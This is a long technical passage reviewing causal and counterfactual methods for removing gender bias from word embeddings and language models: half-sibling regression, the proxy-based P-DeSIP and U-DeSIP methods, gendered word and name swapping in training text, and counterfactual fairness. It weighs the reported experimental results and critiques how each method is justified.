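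The regression also has more predictors (446 gender vectors) than data points (300 dimensions). Unless the gender vectors lie in a smaller subspace, they span all 300 dimensions, so some weighted sum of them reproduces any vector exactly. With α = 0, the prediction for *nurse* or *tree* would equal the word's own vector, and subtracting it would leave the zero vector.

This also undermines the appeal to Schölkopf and colleagues' proof. In this kind of linear regression, independence corresponds to the true, genderless vector being orthogonal to every gender-definition vector. But the gender-definition vectors span the whole space, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. The condition therefore cannot hold exactly for any word with a meaning, and the result depends on the penalty.

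### A softened projection

The singular value decomposition D = USRᵀ shows what the penalty does. The columns of U are orthogonal directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of word vectors, the columns of R are also orthogonal, and S contains a strength sᵢ for each direction uᵢ. The square sᵢ² is the sum of the squared dot products of all 446 gender vectors with uᵢ, so it is large when many of these vectors have large components along uᵢ.

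Substituting this into the solution gives

Dw = Σ [sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + α)] (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

and subtracting it from v gives

v' = Σ [α / (sᵢ² + α)] (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

The method multiplies a word's component along each direction by α/(sᵢ² + α). With α = 60, a word keeps 60/600, or 10%, of its component along a direction with sᵢ² = 540, half along one with sᵢ² = 60, and about 91% along one with sᵢ² = 6.

Hard debiasing removes a word vector's component along one gender direction and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Half-sibling regression acts as a soft projection over a larger subspace, multiplying every component by a factor between 0 and 1.

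The effect of the constant 60 depends on the lengths of the vectors, because the sᵢ² add up to the total squared length of the 446 gender vectors. If each vector had length 1, the average sᵢ² over 300 directions would be about 1.5, and a direction with that value would keep 98% of its component. If the vectors were five times as long, the average would be 37, and a direction with that value would keep 62%. WEFE uses 60 by default and does not rescale the vectors first, so the same setting can change one set of vectors drastically and another hardly at all.

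### What the experiments found

Yang and Feng compared their method with hard debiasing on GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows some of their results, including results from versions of Gonen and Goldberg's tests.

| Measure | Original GloVe | Hard-debiased | Half-sibling regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection on *he* − *she* | 0.0375 | 0.0007 | 0.0218 |
| Clusters match gender | 100% | 80.5% | 94.1% |
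| Classifier accuracy | 99.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.642 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.680 |
| SemBias, all 440 questions | 80.2% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| SemBias, 40 held-out questions | 57.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| WinoBias gap, in points | 30.2 | 15.7 | 2.0 |

Yang and Feng designed the method to remove the similarity that projection leaves among words of the same gender lean. The gains are modest. The neighbour correlations are the lowest in the table, but only slightly. The classifier does as well as it does after hard debiasing, and the clusters are easier to recover. Individual words can change a lot. Before debiasing, *nanny* had fewer than 10 male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours and *warden* had about 90. Afterwards, both had around 60. But the correlation across occupations is still 0.680, so most did not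 even out this much.

SemBias tests whether the vectors still represent gender in words that are gendered by definition. Each question offers four pairs of words. The right answer is the pair that differs by definition in gender, such as *waiter–waitress*, and the wrong answers are a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor–nurse*, and two pairs unrelated to gender. The program chooses the pair whose vector difference is closest to *he* − *she*. On the 40 questions held out from training, it chose correctly 23 times with the original vectors and 4 times with the vectors debiased by half-sibling regression. Guessing would get about 10 right.

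The drop probably occurs because the regression treats gender as bias in any word outside the list of 446. It has no other way to distinguish *waitress* from *nurse*. Forty questions are a small test, but the drop is what one would expect from the formula. Hard debiasing has a milder form of the same problem.

The result is much more impressive on WinoBias, which tests whether a program can tell which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that either match an occupational stereotype or reverse it. With the original vectors, the program scored 76.2 on the stereotyped sentences and 46.0 on the reversed ones. With half-sibling regression, it scored 63.0 and 61.0. The average barely moved, and the score on an ordinary test of the same skill fell only from 66.5 to 66.2. Yang and Feng copied the scores for the original and hard-debiased vectors from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, so differences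 in training may account for a little of the improvement, but they are unlikely to explain the full 28-point reduction in the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences.

Oddly, the gap nearly closed while 94.1% of the most gendered words could still be sorted correctly. One possible explanation is that the regression weakens everything that occupation words share with pronouns, whose own vectors stay the same. The program may then have less basis for linking *nurse* with either *she* or *he*.

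### Brides, bridegrooms and moths

The premise that gender-definition words contain little besides gender is doubtful for many of them. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* that *bride* and *bridegroom* are also about weddings. *Policeman* and *policewoman* are also about the police, and *wizard* and *witch* are also about magic.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose the list contains only *bride* (−1, 3) and *bridegroom* (1, 3), where the first entry is gender and the second is weddings. The squared strengths are 1 + 1 = 2 for gender and 9 + 9 = 18 for weddings. With α = 2, other words keep 2/4 of their gender component and 2/20 of their wedding component. *Florist* moves from (−0.2, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1), losing half of its gender component and nine tenths of its wedding component. Its cosine with the gender direction goes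 from −0.20 to −0.71, so by the usual measure it is now far more female.

Real vectors have hundreds of other entries that would dilute this effect, but the regression always ignores how the words are paired. It therefore treats what *bride* and *bridegroom* have in common the same way as what separates them. *He* and *she* are both pronouns, *mother* and *father* are both parents, and nearly all of the 446 words presumably describe people or animals. These shared features may well be stronger than gender, which would explain why a method meant to remove gender leaves 58% of the average projection on *he* − *she*.

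Ding and colleagues measured the loss of meaning directly. They took the 200 words closest to *wedding* and calculated the average size of their dot products with it, before and after debiasing. The average fell from 11.22 to 4.34 after half-sibling regression, or to 7.01 when the only predictors were differences such as *he* − *she*. For *religion*, it fell from 20.27 to 9.85 and 13.59, respectively.

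This test favours methods that remove less, and a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. Some of the lost similarity to *wedding* may have been due to gender, if the words around *wedding* lean female. That explanation is less convincing for *religion*, where half of the similarity disappeared. The comparison supports the objection but doesn't show how much of the loss was legitimate.

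Yang and Feng's results suggest that the regression did not destroy much meaning, since such a loss should make the vectors worse at measuring word similarity. Instead, agreement with human ratings rose on seven of eight word-similarity tests, and scores on 20 sentence-similarity tests rose by 14.71% on average.

However, removing gender may have had little to do with that improvement. Yang and Liu (2019), in *Causally Denoise Word Embeddings Using Half-Sibling Regression*, ran the same regression with α = 50 and replaced the gender-definition words with 179 function words, such as *the* and *of*. They described what they subtracted as noise. Scores on 20 sentence tests rose by 22.06% for another set of GloVe vectors. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, had already improved word vectors without a causal argument, by damping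 the directions in which they vary most. Damping a few dominant directions seems to help in general. Average scores can rise even if a word's vector loses its connection to weddings.

The same problem arises outside language. *Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data* (Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) studies counts of moths that volunteers and experts attract with lamps. Bright moonlight lowers the counts of every species, so it is a shared source of error, like the telescope. But the true numbers of different species also change together with the seasons. Half-sibling regression would predict one species' count from another's and subtract the prediction, which would remove the seasonal change along with the effect of moonlight.

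Their remedy is to predict each species' count from the time of year, then apply the regression only to what is left over. This works because the season is a single cause that anyone can look up. *Bride* and *florist* likewise share two causes, gender and weddings, but weddings are one of very many topics, and nobody has a measurement of each topic to hold fixed. Using the difference between *bridegroom* and *bride* avoids some of this problem because the wedding component cancels. Ding and colleagues built their own causal method on such differences.

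### What the causal graph contributed

A method without a causal graph arrived at the same formula. In June 2019, before Yang and Feng had finished the final version of their paper, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, described what they called a "soft projection". They compute a matrix from a list of k gendered words,

C = (1/k)DDᵀ [(1/k)DDᵀ + cI]⁻¹

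and multiply other words' vectors by I − C. Along direction uᵢ, this multiplies the component by kc/(sᵢ² + kc). If kc = 60, that is exactly Yang and Feng's formula. One of their word lists even came partly from the same source.

The graph did not produce a new operation, and the method does not intervene on anything. Yang and Feng say that the arrows in their figure indicate "statistical dependency", and no step of the algorithm sets gender to a value and computes the effects. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that the original method assumes a causal structure rather than inferring one, and that the graph can be read without any causal meaning because the proof needs only the independence assumption.

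The causal graph supplied a choice of what to subtract and a reason for that choice. Hard debiasing removes one direction because it separates *he* from *she*, whereas Yang and Feng remove what gender-definition words can predict because, on their account, only gender could have made it predictable. The reason matters because the regression itself is not specific to gender. With *the* and *of* as predictors, the same regression removes "noise".

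The justification for half-sibling regression can be checked, and it does not always hold. *Mother* is associated with caring for people as well as with being female, and if caring helps *mother* predict *nurse*, the regression subtracts it too. Karve and colleagues could only say that their word lists would "hopefully" identify the important directions of bias. Under Yang and Feng's graph, the subtraction is safe only if the gendered words share nothing but gender with the words they predict, a condition that *bride* does not meet.

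## Proxies and resolving variables in a graph of word vectors

*Bride* is associated with women but also with weddings, so a method that subtracts everything *bride* can predict removes too much. A more careful method needs a rule about which influences to remove and which to keep. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two such rules for decisions about people, and Ding and colleagues later applied both to word vectors. Under the erasure methods, gender in the vector of *nurse* is bias if a classifier can find it, whereas under the causal rules it is bias only if it got there by a path that someone has ruled out or by one that nobody has approved.

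### Two rules that can disagree

Kilbertus and colleagues draw a graph in which a protected attribute, such as sex, influences various facts about a person, and a program computes a score from those facts. The analyst can then label some of the variables. A proxy variable is one that the attribute influences and that should not affect the score, such as a first name. A resolving variable is one whose dependence on the attribute the analyst accepts as fair, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. Each label has its own rule:

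- A score R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to another value from outside leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so that Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.
- A score shows unresolved discrimination if any path of arrows runs from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

The proxy rule allows every path except those that someone has named. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, and they use "skeptic viewpoint" for the resolving rule, which allows only the named paths.

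Suppose an employer's score depends on applicants' first names, their degree subjects and the length of their career breaks, and that sex influences all three. The employer labels the name a proxy and the degree a resolving variable, and gives career breaks no label. Both the proxy rule and the resolving rule forbid the path through the name and allow the path through the degree. The proxy rule also allows the path sex → career breaks → score because it contains no proxy, but the resolving rule forbids it because it contains no resolving variable to justify it.

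The data are not enough to choose between the rules, and often not enough even to determine whether a score breaks the resolving rule. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two graphs that produce identical statistics. In one graph, the attribute affects the outcome only through a single feature. The best score equals that feature, so it satisfies the resolving rule if the feature is a resolving variable. In the other graph, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and the best score is the sum of the attribute and a second feature. That score breaks the rule because it uses the attribute itself.

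### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

Removing proxy discrimination takes more than hiding the proxy from the program. Kilbertus and colleagues show why with three linear equations, where A is the attribute, X is another feature and each N stands for unrelated influences:

P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

Intervening on the proxy replaces the first equation with P = p. Substituting the other equations into the score then gives

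R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X)

The score no longer depends on p if λ_P = −λ_X β, which leaves R = λ_X(X − βP).

Let X be an interview mark and let P be 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. If interviewers take off 2 points when they see a woman's name, β is −2. Leaving the name out of the score would not remove the penalty, because the mark already includes it. The formula gives R = λ_X(X + 2P), so the score has to use the name to add the 2 points back. Any other effect of sex on the interview mark stays in the score.

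β has to be a causal effect, and an ordinary comparison of averages can give a badly wrong estimate of it. If women would otherwise score 3 points higher than men, applicants with women's names will average about 1 point more despite the 2-point penalty. An analyst who "regressed out" the name would then subtract about 1 more point from their scores instead of adding back 2. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this shortcut, which is safe only if the attribute does not influence both the proxy and the feature.

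The resolving rule is harder to satisfy than the proxy rule. If a resolving variable E takes the proxy's place and is held fixed, the feature X still adds the term λ_X α_X A to the score. Without access to A, the only obvious remedy is to drop X by setting λ_X = 0, but this also cuts the path A → E → X → R, which the analyst had accepted. If the program may use A, it can keep X and add the term −λ_X α_X A, which cancels only the effect of A that the analyst had not accepted.

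### The same rules for words

Ding and colleagues replace people's attributes with sets of word vectors. Each set is a matrix with 300 rows, one for each coordinate, and one column per word or pair of words.

- D stands for gender itself and consists of differences such as *he* − *she*. Ding and colleagues give the number of pairs as 11 in their text but list 20 in their appendix, among them *father*–*mother* and *sir*–*madam*.
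- P contains the proxies, built from the gendered pairs in the GN-GloVe list, such as *bride* and *bridegroom*.
- Z contains the resolving words, which are nouns and adjectives that correlate with D.
- Y contains the words to debias, the 50,000 most frequent in the vocabulary.
- X contains words from the rest of the vocabulary. To keep the calculation manageable, a word stays in X only if it correlates strongly with at least one word in Y (0.92 or more in one version of the method, 0.80 in the other).

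The version called P-DeSIP applies the proxy rule. Its equations have the same form as those for the job applicants, with D as the attribute and Y as the score:

P = Dα₀ + e₁

X = Dα₁ + Pα₂ + e₂

Y = Pβ₁ + Xβ₂

Fixing P and requiring that Y not depend on it gives β₁ = −α₂β₂, and so Y = (X − Pα₂)β₂. The algorithm has five lines:

1. Predict every word in X from D and P together, and keep α̂₂, the estimated weights on P.
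2. Predict every word in Y from P and X, and keep β̂₂, the estimated weights on X.
3. Compute Ŷ = (X − Pα̂₂)β̂₂.
4. Compute Y⊥ = Y − D(DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀY.
5. Output Ŷ + Y⊥.

The first two lines use partial least squares, a form of regression suited to very large numbers of predictors. It condenses the predictors into a few weighted sums that vary with the outcome, then uses those sums to predict it.

Line 1 differs from half-sibling regression, which predicts a word from gendered words alone and subtracts the whole prediction. P-DeSIP also includes D in the regression, which is meant to separate what *bride* contributes from what gender contributes to both *bride* and the other word. Kilbertus and colleagues called for this correction, but it is fragile here because D and P overlap. Where *father* and *mother* supply columns to both matrices, the regression cannot determine which matrix their contribution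 comes from.

U-DeSIP applies the resolving rule, for use when no list of proxies is available. Z takes the place of P:

Z = Dγ₀ + ε₁

X = Dγ₁ + Zγ₂ + ε₂

Y = Zθ₁ + Xθ₂

With Z fixed, Y still depends on D through the term Dγ₁θ₂. Ding and colleagues remove it by setting θ₂ = 0, so that Y = Zθ₁. The algorithm has four lines:

1. Predict every word in Y from Z and X.
2. Keep only the part due to the resolving words, Ŷ = Zθ̂₁.
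3. Compute Y⊥ as in P-DeSIP.
4. Output Ŷ + Y⊥.

Setting θ₂ to zero, the remedy Kilbertus and colleagues had described, also discards the accepted influence that runs through Z and then X. Ding and colleagues did not need to do this. Because they have D as a matrix, they could have kept X and subtracted its unapproved part, giving Y = Zθ₁ + (X − Dγ₁)θ₂. They could also have used a nonzero θ₂, since the algebra requires only γ₁θ₂ = 0. With far more words in X than columns in D, many combinations of words meet this condition because their gender components cancel.

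### The projection at the end

Both algorithms finish by adding Y⊥, the original vector after an orthogonal projection removes every direction in D. The same projection is the central step of hard debiasing, which removes one direction instead of 11 or 20.

Ŷ is a weighted sum of word vectors, which have plenty of content unrelated to D (e₂ or ε₁ in the equations). Ding and colleagues add Y⊥ because they think Ŷ, as a descendant of D, has lost everything in Y that is unrelated to gender. The final vector therefore includes much of the unrelated content twice.

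In an invented example where each vector has two entries, one for gender and one for everything else, *nurse* is (−0.3, 0.6) and the gender direction D is (1, 0). If the causal steps produce Ŷ = (−0.1, 0.5) and the projection gives Y⊥ = (0, 0.6), the sum is (−0.1, 1.1). The cosine of *nurse* with D shrinks from −0.45 to −0.09. If the second entry were counted only once, the vector would be (−0.1, 0.6) and the cosine −0.16, so part of the apparent debiasing comes from enlarging everything that isn't gender. Ding and colleagues call this step "rather intuitive" and say it needs a more rigorous justification.

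### What the experiments found

The experiments used the same GloVe vectors and many of the same tests as those of Yang and Feng.

| Measure | Original GloVe | Hard-debiased | Half-sibling regression | P-DeSIP | U-DeSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection on *he* − *she* | 0.0375 | 0.0007 | 0.0218 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Clusters match gender | 100% | 80.5% | 94.1% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Classifier accuracy | 99.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
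| Neighbour correlation | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| SemBias, 40 held-out questions | 57.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 97.5% | 50.0% |
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.905 | 1.688 | 1.555 | 1.459 | 1.462 |

The new methods have the best clustering and classification results in the table, but only by a small margin. A classifier still recovers a word's original bias 85.5% of the time.

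In the last two columns, P-DeSIP and U-DeSIP agree almost to the third decimal on everything except SemBias, even though they follow opposite rules and put different words in the middle of the graph. The simplest explanation is that most of the effect comes from the projection, which both methods share. Ding and colleagues could have checked this by testing Y⊥ on its own. Their comparison includes hard debiasing, which removes a single direction, but no method that only removes all the directions in D. The gains over hard debiasing may therefore come from removing more directions rather than from the graph. By one measure, the causal steps even put some gender back. The vector *he* − *she* is a column of D, so Y⊥ has no component along it, and any that remains in a debiased word must come from Ŷ.

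The SemBias results are the best evidence that the graph helps. On the 40 held-out questions, P-DeSIP found the pair that differs in gender by definition 39 times, compared with 23 for the original vectors, 20 for U-DeSIP and 4 for half-sibling regression. P-DeSIP evidently avoids the damage that half-sibling regression did to words like *waitress*. It is unclear why P-DeSIP does so much better than the original vectors, and Ding and colleagues don't explain it.

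Their test of meaning, by contrast, gives no evidence about the graph. An ordinary linear regression on the differences in D, with no proxies, resolving words or X, kept more of the original similarity than half-sibling regression did for *wedding* (7.01 against 4.34, out of 11.22), *family* (10.69 against 8.90, out of 13.51) and *service* (6.67 against 5.61, out of 9.96). These results support using the difference *bridegroom* − *bride* instead of *bride* and *bridegroom* separately, which is a good idea with or without a causal graph.

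On WEAT, the association of gender with science and art fell from 0.987 to below 0.02, but the association with career and family remained large and statistically significant at about 1.46. GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors, reduced the latter to 0.753. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) suggests a reason. In GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a word's position along the gender direction depends mostly on one leading component, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many, so deleting a few directions leaves much of them in place. The choice of words may matter too. Ding and colleagues ran WEAT with male and female first names, but D is built from words such as *he*, *she*, *father* and *mother* and contains no names. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, argue that stereotypical names, rather than gendered words,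 are the main source of bias in static vectors. If so, D leaves out the words most responsible for the bias.

The debiased vectors stayed useful. Agreement with human ratings rose on seven of eight word-similarity tests. Ding and colleagues also took models trained on the original vectors and swapped in debiased ones. The F1 score for labelling parts of speech dropped by 0.013 with P-DeSIP, 0.011 with U-DeSIP and 0.067 with half-sibling regression. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, it dropped by 0.001 with both DeSIP methods and 0.006 with half-sibling regression. When the models were trained on the debiased vectors instead, nearly all the differences disappeared. These tests measure how much debiasing harms the vectors' usefulness, rather than how fair the vectors are. Ding and colleagues did not repeat the WinoBias test, on which half-sibling regression had its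 most impressive result.

More fundamentally, the tests do not match the definition of bias. Under the proxy rule, gender may reach *nurse* through X, so a classifier that recovers gender might be detecting information that the method deliberately kept. Ding and colleagues nonetheless treat lower accuracy as better, as erasure methods do. Clustering, classification and WEAT use only the finished vectors, and Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test on observed data can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination is present. A better score on these tests therefore does not show that the vectors satisfy either causal rule.

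### Who approved the resolving words?

At Berkeley, the argument over whether department choice counted as a resolving variable was about how freely applicants had chosen. U-DeSIP replaces this argument with a correlation. Ding and colleagues define resolving words as those that gender influences in a way "we accept as non-discriminatory", and then select nouns and adjectives by their average cosine similarity to the columns of D.

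A high similarity shows that a word leans towards one gender, but not that the lean is fair, and one would usually look for stereotypes among strongly gendered nouns and adjectives. The selection rule does not exclude words such as *homemaker* and *receptionist* from Z. If *receptionist* were in Z, any influence of gender on *typist* that passed through *receptionist* would count as justified.

Ding and colleagues call their selection "rather heuristic" and expect prior knowledge about resolving variables to improve it. But knowledge of language would not be enough, because the choice also requires a judgement about what is acceptable. Someone would have to decide whether *nurse* may lean female because *caring* does, give a reason, and then do the same for every other word in Z. In cases about jobs and pay, researchers and courts also argue over which paths to permit, but they consider only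 a few at a time.

Calling P a proxy has a similar weakness. A proxy is supposed to be a variable that should not affect the outcome, but the wedding-related part of *bride* clearly should affect *florist*. P-DeSIP subtracts that part anyway and relies on the projection step to restore it.

### What an arrow between two words means

In a causal graph of job applicants, each arrow stands for an event, such as an interviewer reading a name and lowering a mark. The data points are people, and do(P = p) describes an experiment someone could run by sending out identical applications under different names.

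In the graph of words, the data points are the 300 coordinates, as in half-sibling regression. Setting P to a new value would mean overwriting the numbers for *bride*, but doing that in a finished file of vectors would not change any number for *nurse*. The equations describe how well some columns predict others, and prediction can work in either direction.

Ding and colleagues put the 50,000 most frequent words in Y to match Gonen and Goldberg's test, and they drew X from the remaining words. Rare words therefore cause common ones in this graph, and if they had chosen to debias 100,000 words, some of the causes would have become effects. They justify the arrow from Z to X by saying that every English adjective has an adverb form. *Gentle* does have *gently*, but *big* and *old* have no adverb in ordinary use. A rule for forming words is also not a mechanism by which one vector changes another.

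The vectors affect each other during training. A researcher could hold the vector for *bride* at a chosen value, run GloVe again and see how the vector for *nurse* changes. That would be a real intervention, but it would not fit the graph. GloVe adjusts all the vectors together, so *nurse* would also influence *bride*, and the procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues requires a graph without loops. A regression across the coordinates of finished vectors does not estimate the result of that experiment.

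The reason for using proxies also doesn't apply to word vectors. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on names because nobody can assign a person a different sex or race in an experiment. Ding and colleagues repeat the argument, calling D an inherited attribute on which interventions are often impossible. But the vector *he* − *she* is a list of 300 numbers that anyone can change.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two meanings of "proxy". A variable has the capacity to be a proxy if it could recreate the protected attribute, as a postcode can often recreate race. It is used as a proxy if it helps to produce the decision. So many variables have some capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any of them, so Tschantz would prioritize those with the most capacity or with other signs of proxy discrimination. *Bride* has the capacity to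 reveal gender, but Ding and colleagues do not show that its vector helped to produce the vector of *nurse*.

Causal graphs about words can make sense when the arrows stand for a process. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) studies whether a noun's grammatical gender affects which adjectives people use with it. Its model first draws a noun's meaning, represented by a vector, then a gender that depends on the meaning, then adjectives that depend on both. The data points are nouns, and the intervention is clear: changing a noun's gender while keeping its meaning the same, to see whether the adjectives change. Meaning is the only confounder in the graph, and the researchers can adjust for it.

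A researcher can also intervene on the training input. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) alters this input and then trains GloVe from scratch, ten times for each method. The resulting vectors typically showed less gender bias on WEAT than ordinary GloVe vectors, with no significant loss of quality on tests of meaning. In this setup, the text undoubtedly has a causal effect on the vectors. Stańczak cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, projecting out a subspace is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. Under those conditions, plain projection gives the same result as intervening on the text, so it may have a better claim to a causal interpretation than the graph of words does.

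### Later graphs

*A Causal Graph for Learning Gender Debiased Word Embedding* (Feng and Rao, 2023) uses a graph that separates gender information from semantic information within each word, rather than one with arrows between words. Feng and Rao report that the method reduces gender bias and improves the vectors' performance in applications. It avoids the question of how *bride* could have a causal effect on *nurse*, but it needs some way to tell the two kinds of information apart. They can be closely connected, as in *bride*, where gender is part of the word's meaning.

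Work on fixed word vectors continues because they take less computation than a language model's vectors, and much of it is geometric rather than causal. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation* (2026) is one example. "SCM" in its title stands for the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from psychology, although in this literature it usually means "structural causal model".

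Like the rest of the field, causal debiasing research has largely moved from word embeddings to language models. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Causal-Debias, a method that tries to separate the features of a text that determine the right answer from those that only reflect stereotypes. It copies the training examples with gendered or racial terms changed, then trains the model to perform consistently across the versions.

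## Swapping gendered words and names in text

Anyone can change *he* to *she* in a sentence, run a program on both versions and compare the outputs. This is a genuine causal intervention because the text affects the output. On this approach, a program is biased if its output changes when only the mention of gender or race changes.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, built such a test from sentences like "The doctor ran because he was late" and the same sentence with *she*. They gave each sentence a score s, for example for how strongly a program links the pronoun to *the doctor*. The bias for an occupation is the average difference over all pairs of sentences (a, b):

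bias = mean of [s(a) − s(b)]

For a language model, the score was the log-probability of *doctor* after "He is a" or "She is a". Starting from the pronoun keeps the higher overall frequency of *he* from counting as bias. Averaging the absolute differences between the "he" and "she" scores over all occupations gave one figure for the whole model, without letting a male lean for *engineer* cancel a female lean for *nurse*.

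### Training on swapped copies

Lu and colleagues also used the swap to reduce bias, a method they called counterfactual data augmentation. For each training text x with the correct answer y, they added a copy c(x) with the gendered words exchanged and the same answer y. The words came from a hand-picked list of 124 pairs, such as *king* and *queen*. In the more careful version, *her* becomes *him* or *his* depending on the grammar, and words that refer to a named person stay the same, as *queen* does in *Queen Elizabeth*.

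In one program for resolving pronouns, augmentation reduced the bias from 3.00 to 1.03, hard debiasing of the word vectors reduced it to 2.03, and using both reduced it to 0.51. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The two methods differed more in a small language model. Hard debiasing of its vectors after training reduced the bias from 0.054 to 0.015, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 83 to 1,128 because the model's later layers had adapted to the old vectors. Swapping every listed word reduced the bias to 0.008 and left perplexity at 84.

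These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same kind of swap produced both the training copies and the test sentences. Lu and colleagues expected the simple swap to remove the bias they measured. A low score shows that the program has learned to ignore the listed words, but first names, which were not on the list, can also convey gender.

The exception for named people can even increase bias. In "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", *he* refers to Tom and therefore stays the same in the copy, so the training text now links *he* with *executive* twice. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, solved this by swapping first names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicated gender. If *John*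 were paired with *Taylor*, which both sexes use, many swaps would not change the gender. If the common *James* were paired with the rare *Sybil*, *Sybil* would occur almost only in contexts written about men and would in effect become a male name.

They also stopped duplicating the text, because duplication makes nearly every word appear an even number of times, unlike in natural language. Instead, they gave each document a one-half chance of having its gendered words and names swapped, and trained on the result.

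Name swapping reduced the tendency of gendered words to cluster together by 58% on a news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia. It also preserved gender distinctions that are part of a word's meaning. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate on the news corpus from 9.3% to 27.1%, while the swapping methods lowered it. But a classifier could still recover the original gender bias of 88.9% of words on Wikipedia, and hard debiasing was slightly better at reducing WEAT scores. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not consider every remaining association a failure, because pairs such as *engineer* and *car* or *mathematician* and *geometry* are related by subject as well as by gender.

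Lists of gendered word pairs can be wrong or incomplete. Lu and colleagues' list pairs *manager* with *manageress*, which treats *manager* as male even though it now applies to everyone. *Breastfeed* has no counterpart to swap in, and pairs of male and female words leave out people who are neither men nor women.

### Languages in which other words must agree

In Spanish, *el ingeniero experto* means "the skilled engineer". Changing only the noun gives *el ingeniera experto*, which is ungrammatical because the article and the adjective must change too. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handled this in four steps:

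1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, grammatical features and links to other words.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other words must change, using a statistical model of agreement between linked words.
4. Generate the new word forms.

The method produced the correct form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun the researchers had changed themselves. It performed poorly on phrases such as *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), because it could not identify both nouns as describing the same man.

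To measure stereotyping, they trained language models and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases, such as the two forms of "the good engineer". The stereotyping measure fell by an average factor of 2.5, with the smallest reduction in Italian (1.2) and the largest in Spanish (5.0). After simple swapping, by contrast, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than either correct phrase. Intervening on one word can therefore require changing others to keep the sentence grammatical.

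Counterfactual data augmentation became widespread because it is simple to implement, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Researchers are still developing it, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

### Counterfactual fairness

The word "counterfactual" has a broader meaning in the literature on decisions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that A does not influence, and Ŷ the prediction. The requirement is

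P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention sets the attribute to a′. Both sides describe the same person, with the recorded features x and the actual attribute a.

As with the rejected applicant at Berkeley, the calculation has three steps: infer U from the person's record, set the attribute A to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on A. The features in X may also change, because the definition holds fixed only what A does not influence.

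In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A formula that uses the car's colour is unfair on this definition even if it ignores race, because a member of the group might have bought a blue car if they had belonged to another group. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to base the prediction only on things that race does not influence, such as aggressiveness. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness directly, so it has to infer it from a causal model.

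Kusner and colleagues tried this on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. In one version, they predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex, subtracted those predictions, and used only what was left. Half-sibling regression makes a similar subtraction, but its data points are coordinates rather than people. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with all the data to 0.918. This modest loss of accuracy is worth accepting if the causal model is right, but the model can't be fully tested. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and can still imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

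If the background factors are independent of the attribute, a score that uses only those factors has the same distribution in every group. Counterfactual fairness then leads to demographic parity, a purely statistical requirement. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two are the same in general. They can differ, for example, because the original definition of counterfactual fairness permits a score to use something that is associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

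### One CV, two tests

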